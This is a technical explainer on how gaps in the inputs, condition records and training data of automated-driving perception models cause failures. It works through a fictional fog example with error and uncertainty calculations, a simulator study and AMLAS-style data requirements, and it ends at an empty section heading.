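# Specification gaps in the inputs and training data of perception models: how they cause failures and how to find them

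## What a specification is for a learned perception model, and how it falls short

A perception model is a program that turns raw sensor data, such as camera images, into a description of the surroundings, including objects like pedestrians and lane markings. Most are neural networks, which engineers train on labelled examples instead of programming directly. In ordinary software development, a written specification sets out what a program must do, and testers check the program against it. For a perception model, much of that specification does not exist. The training examples take the place of the missing part, along with whatever list of conditions the engineers drew up for data collection and testing. If both omit something important, the model can fail without violating any written requirement.

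In a fictional example, a camera-based pedestrian detector triggers a car's brakes. For every scene, its designers recorded the distance to the pedestrian, how much of the pedestrian other objects hide (occlusion), and the time of day, but they did not record fog. In 1,000 daytime encounters with an unoccluded pedestrian 40 metres ahead, the detector found the pedestrian 961 times. It found 931 of the 950 pedestrians in clear air (98%), but only 30 of the 50 in fog (60%). The records describe all 1,000 encounters identically, so the designers can't use them to separate the foggy encounters from the clear ones.

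Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, found much the same problem in a driving simulator. They took an off-the-shelf detector trained on a general collection of photographs and set the weather to 50% fog, which they judged a plausible driving condition. The detector consistently missed children and sometimes detected adults late. They concluded that the project's assumptions about visibility had never properly covered fog. Five runs for each type of pedestrian are too few to estimate reliably how often such failures happen, but they show how easily a project can leave out a plausible condition.

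### What the examples replace

Requirements engineers keep three things apart, and Bennaceur and colleagues take over the division. The requirements *R* describe what people want to hold in the world, for instance that the car does not hit pedestrians. The domain assumptions *D* describe what holds in the environment whatever the machine does, for instance that pedestrians are visible. The specification *S* describes what the machine must do. The three should fit together as

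$$D, S \models R$$

which reads: if the assumptions hold and the machine does what the specification demands, the requirements hold too. Fog attacks *D*. Once the pedestrian is no longer visible, *R* can fail even though the machine does everything in *S*.

All of this applies to any software, but a perception model adds a difficulty with *S* itself. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) ask, "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" A rule that describes upright figures with two legs leaves out wheelchair users and crouching children, and a rule extended to include them would presumably still fail on someone carrying a mattress. Salay and Czarnecki cite evidence that rules only partly capture human categories of this sort and that people also need examples. This is why engineers turned to learning from examples, which made the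 training data an implicit specification. The labels define what counts as a pedestrian, and the choice of images defines the conditions in which the detector has to work. Leaving foggy images out of the collection is nearly the same as specifying that the detector may ignore pedestrians in fog, even though nobody wrote that down.

Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set is not an adequate specification. A specification is valuable for safety because it covers a potentially infinite set of cases. For example, "every pedestrian within 50 metres" includes pedestrians whom no one has ever photographed. A training set is finite, so it is necessarily incomplete, and it is not guaranteed to represent the inputs the model will meet. Even if it does represent them, it may contain few of the dangerous cases, because those tend to be rare, and the world can change after the data is collected.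 Training also does not verify the model. It makes the model agree with the training set, as far as the model and the learning algorithm allow, but does not establish how the model behaves on other inputs.

Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how much a missing specification limits verification and testing. ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for vehicle electronics, recommends many methods for verifying and testing software. They scored how many of these remain usable, weighting each by the strength of the recommendation. Without a specification, about half remain usable for both verification (0.50) and testing (0.52), even assuming that engineers can read the program's inner workings. With a specification but an unreadable program, nearly all the testing methods remain usable (0.97), but only about a quarter of the verification methods do (0.26). The scores depend on Salay and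 Czarnecki's judgment of which methods apply, but at least for testing, the missing specification clearly does more damage than the opacity of neural networks.

Written specifications are incomplete too. Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles*, hold that nobody can completely define an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. Anything physically possible can happen on a road, so every line between relevant and irrelevant conditions is wrong somewhere. Extreme weather is one of their examples of what designers might overlook, even on a motorway. This makes Salay and Czarnecki's contrast one of degree, but the contrast remains. A reviewer can notice that fog is missing from a page of conditions just by reading it, but she would have to think of fog first to notice that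 it is missing from half a million images.

Safety engineers call what both kinds of specification leave open the semantic gap. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) uses a definition from Bergenhem and colleagues, "the gap between intended and specified functionality". The gap opens when people's intentions, which are implicit and often ambiguous, are more varied than the explicit text. Burton and Herd trace it to the complexity of the environment, the complexity of the system, and the transfer of decisions from people to machines. For example, a human driver with the vague instruction not to hit anyone slows down in fog without being told to, but a detector has only its training and the conditions its designers thought of.

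A more detailed written specification narrows the gap but cannot close it. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, observe that one can describe an intersection by its lanes, signs and traffic, then add illumination, weather, colour and texture, but that the combinations at pixel level are practically infinite. The written description of the ODD therefore stays coarse. In their view, it should guide data collection, and recording in varied real conditions should capture the finer detail that no one can list.

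### Insufficiencies and faults

The terms for failures of this kind come from ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which addresses the risk from functional insufficiencies. These are of two kinds. A specification insufficiency is a gap or error in what the system was required to do or take into account. A performance insufficiency is a limit of the built system that appears even where the requirements are adequate. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) gives an example of each for an object detector. Engineers may specify a detection range too short for the roads in question, or the detector may miss too many obstacles whatever its range.

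An insufficiency causes harm only in certain circumstances. The fog example follows the chain of cause and effect that Czarnecki and Kuwajima lay out from the standard. The insufficiency is that the designers did not account for fog. The triggering condition is the combination of circumstances that turns the insufficiency into a wrong output, in this case a pedestrian in fog. The detector then reports an empty road and the car does not brake, which ISO calls hazardous behaviour at the level of the vehicle. Whether anyone is harmed depends on the rest of the scene. The car may hit a pedestrian in the lane unless she jumps clear or a driver takes over, but one on the pavement is unharmed.

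Much of the work under ISO 21448 consists of finding triggering conditions before vehicles meet them on the road. Burton and Herd describe the aim as identifying as many of these conditions as possible, so that engineers can deal with them, and reducing the remaining unknown unknowns, which are hazardous conditions that nobody has yet recognized as hazardous. Fog was an unknown unknown for the fictional design team because, although everyone knew that fog exists, nobody had identified it as a hazard for this detector.

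All of this can happen without a fault. FAME's *Fault* (2025), an entry in a taxonomy for automated mobility, follows ISO 26262 in defining a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a failure. Water in the camera's connector is a fault, and replacing the connector fixes the problem. In the fog, every component works as built, so a new camera of the same type would deliver the same washed-out picture and the model would still miss the pedestrian. ISO 26262 guards against departures from specified behaviour, and Salay and Czarnecki stress that it presupposes a complete specification of the safety requirements. A specification that does not mention fog defines no behaviour in fog from which the system could depart.

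The standards are meant to be used together. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), ISO 26262 covers systematic faults and random hardware faults in all of a vehicle's electronics, ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, and the newer ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI components and relies on the other two. But Czarnecki and Kuwajima place functional insufficiencies of components within the scope of both older standards, and find that ISO 26262 does not cover them adequately when the component is an AI model.

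### A contract with a tolerated failure rate

To say where a specification falls short, it helps to have one in a form with separate parts. Burton and Herd state the safety requirement on a learned model as a contract. For every input that meets certain assumptions *A*, the model's output must meet certain guarantees *G*. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, writes this as

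$$\forall i \in I:\; A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M(i))$$

where *I* is the set of possible inputs and *M(i)* is the output of the model, with any post-processing, for the input *i*. For the detector, *A* might say that the pedestrian is within 50 metres, that the light is daylight and that the lens is clean. *G* might say that the detector reports her in time for the car to stop.

No realistic model meets such a contract for every input. The workable version therefore tolerates some failures:

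$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,A(i)\,\wedge\,G(i,M(i))} P(i)}{\sum_{i:\,A(i)} P(i)} \;\ge\; AC$$

*P(i)* is the probability of encountering input *i* within the ODD, and *AC* is the acceptance criterion. Of the inputs that satisfy the assumptions, weighted by how often they occur, at least a share *AC* must also satisfy the guarantees, so the tolerated failure rate is 1 − *AC*.

With an *AC* of 0.95, which is far too lenient for a real car but keeps the arithmetic simple, the fictional detector passes, because its share over the thousand encounters is 0.961. If the manufacturer then sells the car in a river valley where fog accompanies 20% of such encounters instead of 5%, the share falls to 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.904, and the same detector fails. Only *P* has changed. Nobody knows *P*, and Burton concedes that no one can ever characterise it perfectly for a system as complex as automated driving.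 In practice, engineers count failures in a test set and give each sample equal weight, so whoever picks the test images also picks *P*.

The 0.961 is also an average, and an average can meet the criterion even when the model does badly in one condition, here fog at 60%. Burton allows for guarantees that limit this, such as a maximum number of consecutive errors or an even spread of errors across classes of input. Requiring an even spread would have revealed the poor performance in fog, but only if someone had defined fog as a class.

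### Where the gap can sit

A gap in the assumptions *A* is the simplest case, and it can cause harm in two ways. If the assumptions don't mention fog, foggy inputs satisfy them, so the manufacturer has guaranteed performance in fog without anyone having considered it. If the assumptions require good visibility, foggy inputs violate them, and the contract holds trivially because it requires nothing of the model in fog. Excluding fog may be sensible, but only if another part of the car detects it and slows the car down or hands over control.

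A gap in *G* is harder to see, because the guarantee may look precise. Burton lists what the requirement to detect a pedestrian in the road leaves open: which characteristics make something a pedestrian, from what distance and at what degree of occlusion the detector must find one, and how many consecutive misses the system can tolerate before it does something unsafe. The last item matters because, as Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out, the car can make up for a single missed frame by braking harder later, but a miss that persists as the car approaches ends in a collision. A guarantee that counts each frame separately does not distinguish these two cases.

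A specification can include exact numbers and still miss failures. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) gives a guarantee for a simulated detector: for "any object classified as a pedestrian" within 30 metres ahead, the confidence score must stay above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. This does not cover pedestrians whom the detector never classifies as pedestrians, so, as worded, a detector that found nobody would comply.

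The third place a specification can fall short is the data. Even if *A* and *G* both mention fog, the training images may contain almost none. An engineer would call this a coverage gap, meaning that the data contain too few examples of some conditions inside the ODD. Wrong or inconsistent labels are also data defects, since they change what the model learns to count as a pedestrian. Burton and Herd class such defects as a form of specification insufficiency because they consider the chosen datasets an implicit specification. Burton's paper from the year before instead treated limitations of the training data as a cause of insufficiency in the trained model.

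The later usage seems the better one for practical work. Seen only from the outside, a detector that misses pedestrians in fog generalises poorly, and poor generalisation is a performance insufficiency. That label sends the engineers off to improve the model. If the images contain no fog, though, the model has done what its implicit specification asked, and the people to talk to are those who decided what to collect. (What the dataset requirements should contain is a subject of its own.)

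Burton and Herd sort the sources of both insufficiencies along three dimensions: the input space and task, the data, and the model. In the fog example, failures that look alike on the road can come from any of the three. The source is the input space and task if the designers never considered fog, or never decided how dense it can get before the detector is no longer required to work. It is the data if they specified this but collected only forty foggy images. It is the model if they collected plenty of images but the network is too small to make use of them or has overfitted to incidental details. Several of these can be true at once.

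### Sensor input and condition variables

"The designers left out fog" could refer to the sensor input or to the condition variables, and the two readings lead to different conclusions. The sensor input is what the perception model receives, in this case pixels. Condition variables are recorded descriptions of the scene, such as distance or time of day, that analysts use to describe how the model behaves. Some papers call condition variables "input features", which can be confusing because the perception model usually never receives them. Abrecht and colleagues similarly distinguish the distribution of sensor data, which the network receives, from the distribution of weather, road features and traffic, which people use to describe the ODD.

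In the running example, the condition variables omit fog, but it still appears in the pixels as lost contrast and grey edges. The detector could therefore learn to cope with it in principle, as the results of Bennaceur and colleagues suggest. They trained their detector further on 1,000 labelled child pedestrians from a simulated dataset, chosen to add children and poor visibility, and successful braking in 50% fog rose from 0% to 100%. The camera images must already have held enough information. These are again very few runs in simulated fog, so they suggest only that the same improvement is possible on real roads.

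If fog is dense enough, the image is the same grey whether or not a pedestrian stands in it, and further training on such images cannot help. The gap is then in the sensor input, and a remedy has to add new information, for instance from a radar, or keep the car from driving in such fog. Analysts can also record a condition variable that the detector has no access to. Czarnecki and Kuwajima give the example of road friction, which determines whether weak braking causes harm but does not affect the camera.

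Either omission provably leaves errors that no change of model can remove, but the affected model differs. An omission from the sensor input limits the perception model, while one from the condition variables limits whatever analysts build on those variables. This includes a reliability estimator, a second, readable model that predicts how well the perception model will do in given conditions. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses condition variables to group an object detector's behaviour by human-readable operating conditions, identifies the groups in which the detector was reliable, and turns them into a written ODD. This ODD can exclude fog only if fog was among the recorded conditions.

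### Confidence scores

Detectors attach a score between 0 and 1 to each object they report, but the score alone may not reveal the effect of the fog. It can be read as a probability only if the detector is calibrated. In Burton's example, about 80% of the objects that a calibrated detector reports with a score of 0.8 should be correct detections. Burton and Herd warn that the raw scores of a neural network are often not calibrated. Learning theory assumes that the samples are independent, that there are enough of them, and that the distribution is the same in training as in use. Practice often violates all of these assumptions.

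Calibration is also measured as an average, which can hide poor calibration in a condition missing from the specification. Suppose the fictional detector reports 1,000 objects with scores close to 0.8, 900 of them in clear air and 100 in fog. If 765 of the clear-air reports (85%) and 35 of the fog reports are correct, the total is 800 of 1,000. The detector therefore appears perfectly calibrated on the whole set, although a score of 0.8 in fog means a 35% chance of being right. The calculation also leaves out the pedestrians the detector missed, since it gives a score only to what it reports.

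## Why a missing input leaves errors that no change of model removes

Two scenes can produce identical inputs to a model but have different correct answers. The model gives the same answer to both, so it either gets one wrong or hedges between them. A larger network or longer training doesn't help, because neither adds the information needed to tell the scenes apart. One can calculate the resulting error and see from the calculation what must stay fixed for this claim to hold.

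Let *Y* be the outcome to predict, *X* the available inputs and *Z* the missing input. The best possible predictor from *X* alone cannot do better than the best possible predictor from *X* and *Z*, since a predictor given both can ignore *Z*. The size of the difference between them is more useful to know.

### The cost of leaving something out

Start with squared error, the squared difference between prediction and outcome. For any predictor *f* that uses only *X*, the expected squared error at a given *X* is

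$$E[(Y-f(X))^2\mid X]=\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)+\big(E[Y\mid X]-f(X)\big)^2$$

This follows from adding and subtracting *E[Y|X]* inside the square and multiplying out. The cross term drops out because, for any given *X*, the deviations of *Y* from its mean average to zero. Only the last term depends on the model, and it is zero if the model predicts the mean of *Y* for that *X*. The variance is therefore the lowest error that any model using these inputs can reach.

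The law of total variance then divides the floor into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)=E[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X,Z)\mid X]+\mathrm{Var}(E[Y\mid X,Z]\mid X)$$

The first part would remain even if *Z* were known. The second part comes from the missing input and measures how much the expected outcome varies with *Z* when *X* is fixed. Because it is a variance, it is positive unless *Z* makes no difference to the expected outcome at that *X*.

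Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, reach the same equation. They interpret its second part as the average squared bias from omitting *Z*, and one of their examples is an automated car without radar or lidar. They describe the true distribution of *Y* given *X* as "the best any model can achieve".

### The fog example in numbers

Suppose the fictional design team now wants a reliability estimator, which forecasts for each frame whether the detector will find the pedestrian. The team takes a new batch of daytime frames from a foggy autumn. All of them show an unoccluded pedestrian 40 metres ahead, and 30% have fog. The detector finds the pedestrian in 95% of the clear frames and 40% of the foggy ones. (These rates are lower than the earlier ones because a single frame gives the detector only one chance.) *Y* is 1 if the detector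 finds the pedestrian and 0 if it doesn't, *X* is the recorded distance, occlusion and time of day, and *Z* is fog.

All the frames have the same *X*, so without fog in the records the best forecast is the overall rate, 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.785. Its Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, is 0.785 × 0.215 = 0.169. If the team records fog, it can forecast 0.95 in clear air and 0.40 in fog, and the score falls to 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.105. The difference equals the second part of the variance, 0.7 × 0.3 × (0.95 − 0.40)² = 0.064.

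Any estimator, whether a lookup table or a neural network, has to give the same forecast to all frames that share a description, so none can score below 0.169 except by luck in a small sample. A model can easily do worse, as does the estimator in the table that was fitted only to clear-air frames and therefore forecasts 0.95 every time.

| Forecast | Brier score, clear frames | Brier score, foggy frames | Brier score, all frames | Log loss, all frames (bits) |
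|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 everywhere | 0.048 | 0.543 | 0.196 | 0.987 |
| 0.785 everywhere | 0.075 | 0.388 | 0.169 | 0.751 |
| 0.95 in clear air, 0.40 in fog | 0.048 | 0.240 | 0.105 | 0.492 |

Recording fog makes some forecasts less certain. In clear air the variance of the outcome falls from 0.169 to 0.048, but in fog it rises to 0.240, because the success rate there is 40%, which is close to 50%, where variance is highest. Gruber and colleagues prove that this can happen in general: a model without *Z* may understate the uncertainty for some values of *Z* even though it overstates it for others. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, gives the example of a property that looks almost certain not to sell until one learns that it is a penthouse on Park Avenue, which moves the chance of a sale towards one half.

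The gap in the average score also depends on how common fog is. In the first batch of 1,000 encounters, 5% had fog, and the success rate was 98% without fog and 60% with it. The same formula gives a gap of only 0.007 for that batch, about a ninth of 0.064. Yet the forecast for a foggy encounter was nearly as far off there (0.961 against a true 0.60) as it is now (0.785 against 0.40). A small gap in the average score is therefore weak evidence that a missing input is harmless.

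### Other ways of scoring

These results are not specific to squared error. Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, prove that more information never worsens the ideal forecast under any strictly proper score, meaning one that gives a forecaster the best expected result only for stating the true probabilities. The ideal forecasts with and without the extra information score equally only if the outcome is independent of that information given *X*. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that the ideal forecast is unique, so any other forecast from the same information has a worse average score.

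Log loss is another strictly proper score. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so confident mistakes cost a great deal. The floor is now the conditional entropy *H(Y|X)*, the average uncertainty about *Y* that remains given *X*, and the cost of the missing input is the conditional mutual information

$$I(Y;Z\mid X)=H(Y\mid X)-H(Y\mid X,Z)$$

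For the foggy frames this is 0.751 − 0.492 = 0.259 bits per frame. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) treats this quantity as the general limit in forecasting. In that paper, extra variables help only as far as they raise the mutual information with the outcome, and every limit is relative to a stated set of information.

Accuracy, the percentage of correct yes-or-no guesses, is not a strictly proper score, and it can show no harm from a missing input. With the first batch's success rates, the best guess is "found" in both clear air and fog, because the rate in fog is still 60%. Knowing about the fog would not change any guess, so a team that judged its estimator by accuracy alone would conclude that fog wasn't worth recording.

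### What has to stay fixed

The error floor is the error of an ideal forecast, and every trained model's error is somewhere above it. Holzmann and Eulert state that more information gives better forecasts if the forecasting mechanisms are correctly specified. A badly fitted estimator that takes fog as an input can still have a higher error than a well-fitted one that doesn't.

More important in practice, "no architecture helps" is true only while the inputs stay the same, and new architectures often use new inputs. A detector that takes ten successive frames gets more information than one that takes a single frame, as does a network that takes the full image when its predecessor took a shrunken copy. If either does better in fog, that is not a counterexample, because *X* has changed and the error floor may be lower.

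A filter that removes haze from the image, by contrast, computes its output from the same pixels. A detector running on the filtered image is therefore still a function of the original image, and its error cannot fall below the original floor. The filter may well bring the error closer to that floor, because a real detector has room for improvement and the filter may bring out contrast that the network had not learned to use.

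The missing input also does less harm if something in *X* is correlated with it. Suppose the team's records include the fog-lamp switch, which drivers turn on in 80% of the foggy frames and 10% of the clear ones, and the lamps themselves have no effect on the detector. An estimator that uses the switch can reach a Brier score of 0.138 instead of 0.169, which removes about half of the increase in the score caused by not recording fog. A flexible model may find such a substitute by itself. The improvement then comes from information about fog that was already in *X*, but an engineer might think that a better model had made up for the missing input.

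Changing the detector can also lower the floor in the fog example, because the forecasts are about whether this detector finds the pedestrian. If the team retrains it to succeed in 90% of the foggy frames, the error due to not recording fog drops to 0.7 × 0.3 × (0.95 − 0.90)² = 0.0005. The reliability estimator still can't tell which frames are foggy, but this now adds little error to its forecasts. "Whatever the model" therefore refers to the estimator, and it holds as long as the perception model stays the same.

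For the perception model, *Y* is whether a pedestrian is there, and *X* is the image. As long as faint outlines survive in the pixels, a model that ignores them has an error above its floor, and better training or a better network can reduce that error. When dense fog makes the images uniformly grey, no change of model can remove the error that remains. If a pedestrian is present behind the fog in 10% of these images, the best a detector can do is report a probability of 0.1 every time, which gives a Brier score of 0.09. Adding fog as an input would not help, since the image already shows it. So the two models can be missing different inputs: fog for the reliability estimator, and whatever the fog hides for the perception model.

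### Confidence is a poor guide to what is missing

Trained networks often report high confidence when they lack information, where an ideal forecaster would hedge, so looking for low confidence is not a reliable way to find missing inputs. Aravantinos and Schlicht (2020), in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, attribute this partly to the labels. In ordinary classification training, each label gives the correct class a probability of one and the others zero, so training rewards outputs near certainty. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, cite a result that networks built from rectified linear units, a very common component, can report arbitrarily high probabilities on inputs far from the training data. A detector can thus miss a pedestrian in fog and report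 with near certainty that the road is empty.

Even when a network does report low confidence, the score does not identify the cause. Willers and colleagues name two reasons why a network may be unable to predict accurately. Its training data may be too small or unrepresentative, which calls for more examples, or the input itself may be uncertain, for example because of motion blur, which calls for a better input.

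### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers call these two kinds of uncertainty aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, and more data does not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. The error caused by the missing fog variable is hard to classify. It looks aleatoric, because a million more frames with the same three recorded conditions would leave it at 0.064. But it was not random, because anyone who looked out of the window could see whether there was fog.

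*Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) makes the division between epistemic and aleatoric (or "aleatory") uncertainty depend on the modeller. An uncertainty is epistemic if she sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatoric if she sees none. The survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) takes the same view, quoting Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen that the two concepts are unambiguous only "within the confines of a model of analysis". The same uncertainty can therefore be aleatoric in one model and epistemic in another.

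*Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the example of someone predicting how far cars on a motorway travel in a given time without measuring their speed. The distances look random however many cars she observes, but most of that randomness disappears once she records the speeds. Gruber and colleagues use the example of a die roll, which is pure chance to the players but would be predictable to someone who could measure the die's position and every rotation. They therefore define aleatoric uncertainty relative to the chosen inputs, as *Var(Y|x)*, and count all other uncertainty as epistemic.

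On that definition, all of the 0.169 is aleatoric if the team doesn't record fog, and 0.105 is aleatoric if it does. Even the 0.105 depends on what the team records. If the detector always gives the same output for the same image, someone who knew every pixel could in principle work out each result in advance. The remaining variation must then come from other things the records omit, perhaps the exact density of the fog or the colour of a coat. Aravantinos and Schlicht compare neural networks with hardware. Engineers treat hardware failures as random because nobody can know the state of every atom in the device, and a neural network can seem just as random when a pedestrian shifts slightly in the image and the output changes.

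Calling an error irreducible therefore means little unless the engineer names the inputs. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* similarly recommends being clear about the assumptions in engineering generally, where the two kinds of uncertainty often occur together.

According to *JUCAL*, more samples reduce epistemic uncertainty, while more features per sample reduce aleatoric uncertainty but can increase epistemic uncertainty. With 100 frames, 30 of them foggy, recording fog means the team has to estimate two success rates instead of one, each from fewer frames. The expected estimation error rises from about 0.0017 to 0.0029 on the Brier scale, which is small compared with the 0.064 reduction in error from recording fog. But ten yes-or-no variables would divide the same 100 frames into 1,024 combinations, most of which would be empty.

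### Why a coverage gap is different

Empty combinations are coverage gaps, which more data can close. Suppose the camera image shows fog well enough, but all the training images come from clear days. Once the detector has learned from examples how pedestrians look in fog, it can apply this to every later frame. More data cannot replace a missing input, because the input's value changes from frame to frame. A reliability estimator with no input that indicates fog cannot determine whether the next frame is foggy, however many earlier frames the team has collected.

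The examples have to come from the gap. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a simple construction. There are two regions, and a hidden bit determines the labels in the second. All the training data come from the first region, where the labels are coin tosses independent of the bit. Any quantity of such data leaves the uncertainty about the second region at one bit, but a single observation from the second region removes it. If the labels in the second region are instead wrong 10% of the time, Young's bound implies that ten observations from there reduce the uncertainty from 0.53 bits to less than 0.01.

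Ordinary data collection usually falls between these extremes, with a few examples from the gap among a great many others. Young shows that the number of samples needed then grows in inverse proportion to the gap's share of the data. If one frame in 10,000 contains fog, a random collection of 10,000 frames will have about one foggy frame in it, and the detector will learn next to nothing about fog. Going out on a foggy morning is much cheaper. (How to find such gaps in a dataset is a matter for the inspection of the data.)

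On this basis Young splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can reduce and a part that only data from elsewhere can reduce. The standard definition, "reducible with more data", covers only the first. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues for replacing the whole division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty because it leads to contradictions. The old terms seem usable enough for work on perception models, as long as people say which inputs and which source of data they mean.

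### Five detectors in simulated fog

If errors come from missing information rather than from the model, different models should all fail in the same conditions. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*. In the driving simulator CARLA, they had a car approach a stop sign at 30 miles per hour and ran five detectors on its camera footage: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, DETR50, DETR101 and RT-DETR. They averaged the five confidence scores for the sign, counting any score below 0.20 as zero. To pass, the average had to reach 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, its stopping distance on a dry road.

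The first set of experiments combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog density, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of occlusion, including none, giving 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. Another 1,056 scenarios used more extreme conditions and added obstacles such as trees and poles, as well as stop signs with graffiti or altered colours.

The detectors did well in many scenarios in the first set. Fog and a low sun were the most harmful weather conditions. Vassilev and colleagues found that YOLOv8's average confidence fell at every degree of occlusion as fog density rose from 0% to 67%, and they report similar trends for the other detectors. In one scenario, the sun was 10 degrees below the horizon, the fog density was 33%, there was cloud and some rain, and a parked ambulance hid part of the sign. The five detectors' average confidence was negligible at the stopping distance and reached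 0.75 only 11 or 12 metres from the sign. Fog of 71% with a low sun and an altered sign gave nearly the same result. In every foggy scenario they describe in detail, something also covers or alters the sign, so these cases do not isolate the effect of fog.

The result doesn't establish that the images no longer contained the sign in any usable form, because the detectors have too much in common. All five learned from the same collection of photographs, MS COCO, a deliberate choice by Vassilev and colleagues to make the detectors comparable. If that collection has few stop signs in fog, all five have the same coverage gap. They also all faced simulated images after training on photographs, and Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that CARLA is not photorealistic and that its weather is notably simplified. The shared gap is worth taking seriously because Bennaceur and colleagues restored an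 off-the-shelf detector's performance in simulated fog by retraining it, without any new sensor.

One of the clear-weather scenarios shows this better than the foggy ones. The stop sign had altered contrast, texture and colour, but there was no fog, cloud or rain. The average confidence of the five detectors was around 0.65 between about 44 and 35 metres from the sign. By 32 metres it had dropped to about 0.15, and the detectors largely agreed on the low value. A lack of visual detail can hardly explain the drop, because the sign took up more of the image as the car came closer. Evidently, all five detectors can fail to recognise a sign in plain view, presumably because they learned similar things from similar pictures.

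Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence, both of what the input contains and of safety. In a test with a real car at 25 miles per hour, a person stood partly in front of the sign, and all five detectors missed the sign at the stopping distance of 19 metres. Vassilev and colleagues use the spread of the scores as a rough substitute for uncertainty, and warn that a small spread around a low average means that every model is failing at once. Young gives a theoretical reason for the same caution. Under one idealised form of training, the disagreement within an ensemble shrinks to zero while the real uncertainty does not change. Retraining the five detectors on foggy images would be more informative than comparing them. If they improved, the image must have held enough information. If they did not, a missing input would become more plausible, though the new images might still be too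 few or the networks too small to learn from them.

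## Writing down what the inputs and the data must capture

Anyone collecting foggy images has to decide how dense the fog should be, how far away the pedestrians should be and how many images are enough. In *Practical guidance*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson conclude that any argument for a model's safety has to consider these choices explicitly, because the data "encode the requirements".

AMLAS, the University of York's method for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems, devotes one of its six stages to specifying and preparing the data. Before this stage, engineers derive safety requirements for the learned model from those for the whole system. They then turn the model's requirements into data requirements, justify the data requirements in a report, and produce three separate datasets: one for developing the model, one for the developers' own tests and one for an independent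 final test. They also log how they generated the data and check it against the data requirements.

AMLAS leaves the details to each project. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) worked them out for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. When its radar finds an object on a collision course, a camera model decides whether the object is a pedestrian. The safety case is public, so readers can use it as a guide to AMLAS and trace a requirement through to the data and the test results. It is not a guide to ISO/PAS 8800, the automotive document on AI components, which was published later and which Borg and colleagues mention only as something future safety arguments will have to satisfy.

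### From the hazard to a list of conditions

The procedure starts from the hazard, because the hazard determines which wrong outputs matter. Borg and colleagues identified two hazards for SMIRK in a workshop. It might miss a pedestrian, which could well be fatal, though the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something that isn't a pedestrian ("ghost braking"), which they rated slightly less severe but almost impossible for the driver to counteract. The model needs examples of every kind of pedestrian it may meet to prevent misses, and examples of things that aren't pedestrians to prevent ghost braking. A team that starts from the task of detecting pedestrians can easily forget the second set of examples.

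The ODD then limits the search. SMIRK's ODD is deliberately tiny: a rural single-lane road in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, no other traffic, a top speed of 70 km/h and at most one pedestrian, who moves slower than 15 km/h. The fictional design team has a harder job because its car also drives through a foggy river valley, and the team has to ask what in that valley could change the detector's output.

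One way to avoid missing something a camera's data must capture is to follow the light from the sun to the lens. The sun's height and direction matter, and the air may hold fog, rain or spray. The light then reflects off a pedestrian, whose size, posture and clothing matter too. A parked car may block some of it before it reaches the lens, which may be dirty. Behaviour has to be listed separately, because a single image shows little about a pedestrian's route and speed, which determine whether the car will hit her.

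### Sensors, data or records

For each condition on the list, the team decides whether the sensors must capture it, whether the data must include variation in it, and whether it must appear in the records; all three are necessary for fog.

The sensors' output must still depend on whether a pedestrian is present. To test this in fog, the team can photograph the same road with and without a pedestrian 50 metres ahead. If the two pictures differ by no more than the camera's noise, the specification has to add a sensor or exclude fog of that density. If they differ by more, fog of that density belongs in the training and test data. The records should note any condition whose effect someone will later want to check, including some that the camera doesn't capture.

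| Condition | Sensors | Data | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Must still show a pedestrian at 50 m | From clear air to the densest fog in the ODD | Visibility in metres |
| Low sun | Must not lose the pedestrian in glare | Different heights and directions | Time, place and heading, which give the sun's position |
| Crossing away from a crosswalk | Must show movement over successive frames | At every distance in the range | The pedestrian's path |
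| Clothing | No extra demand | Different colours and contrasts | For a sample of images, since labelling is slow |
| Road friction | Not needed for detection | Not needed for detection | Needed to judge whether late braking does harm |

### Ranges, steps and counts

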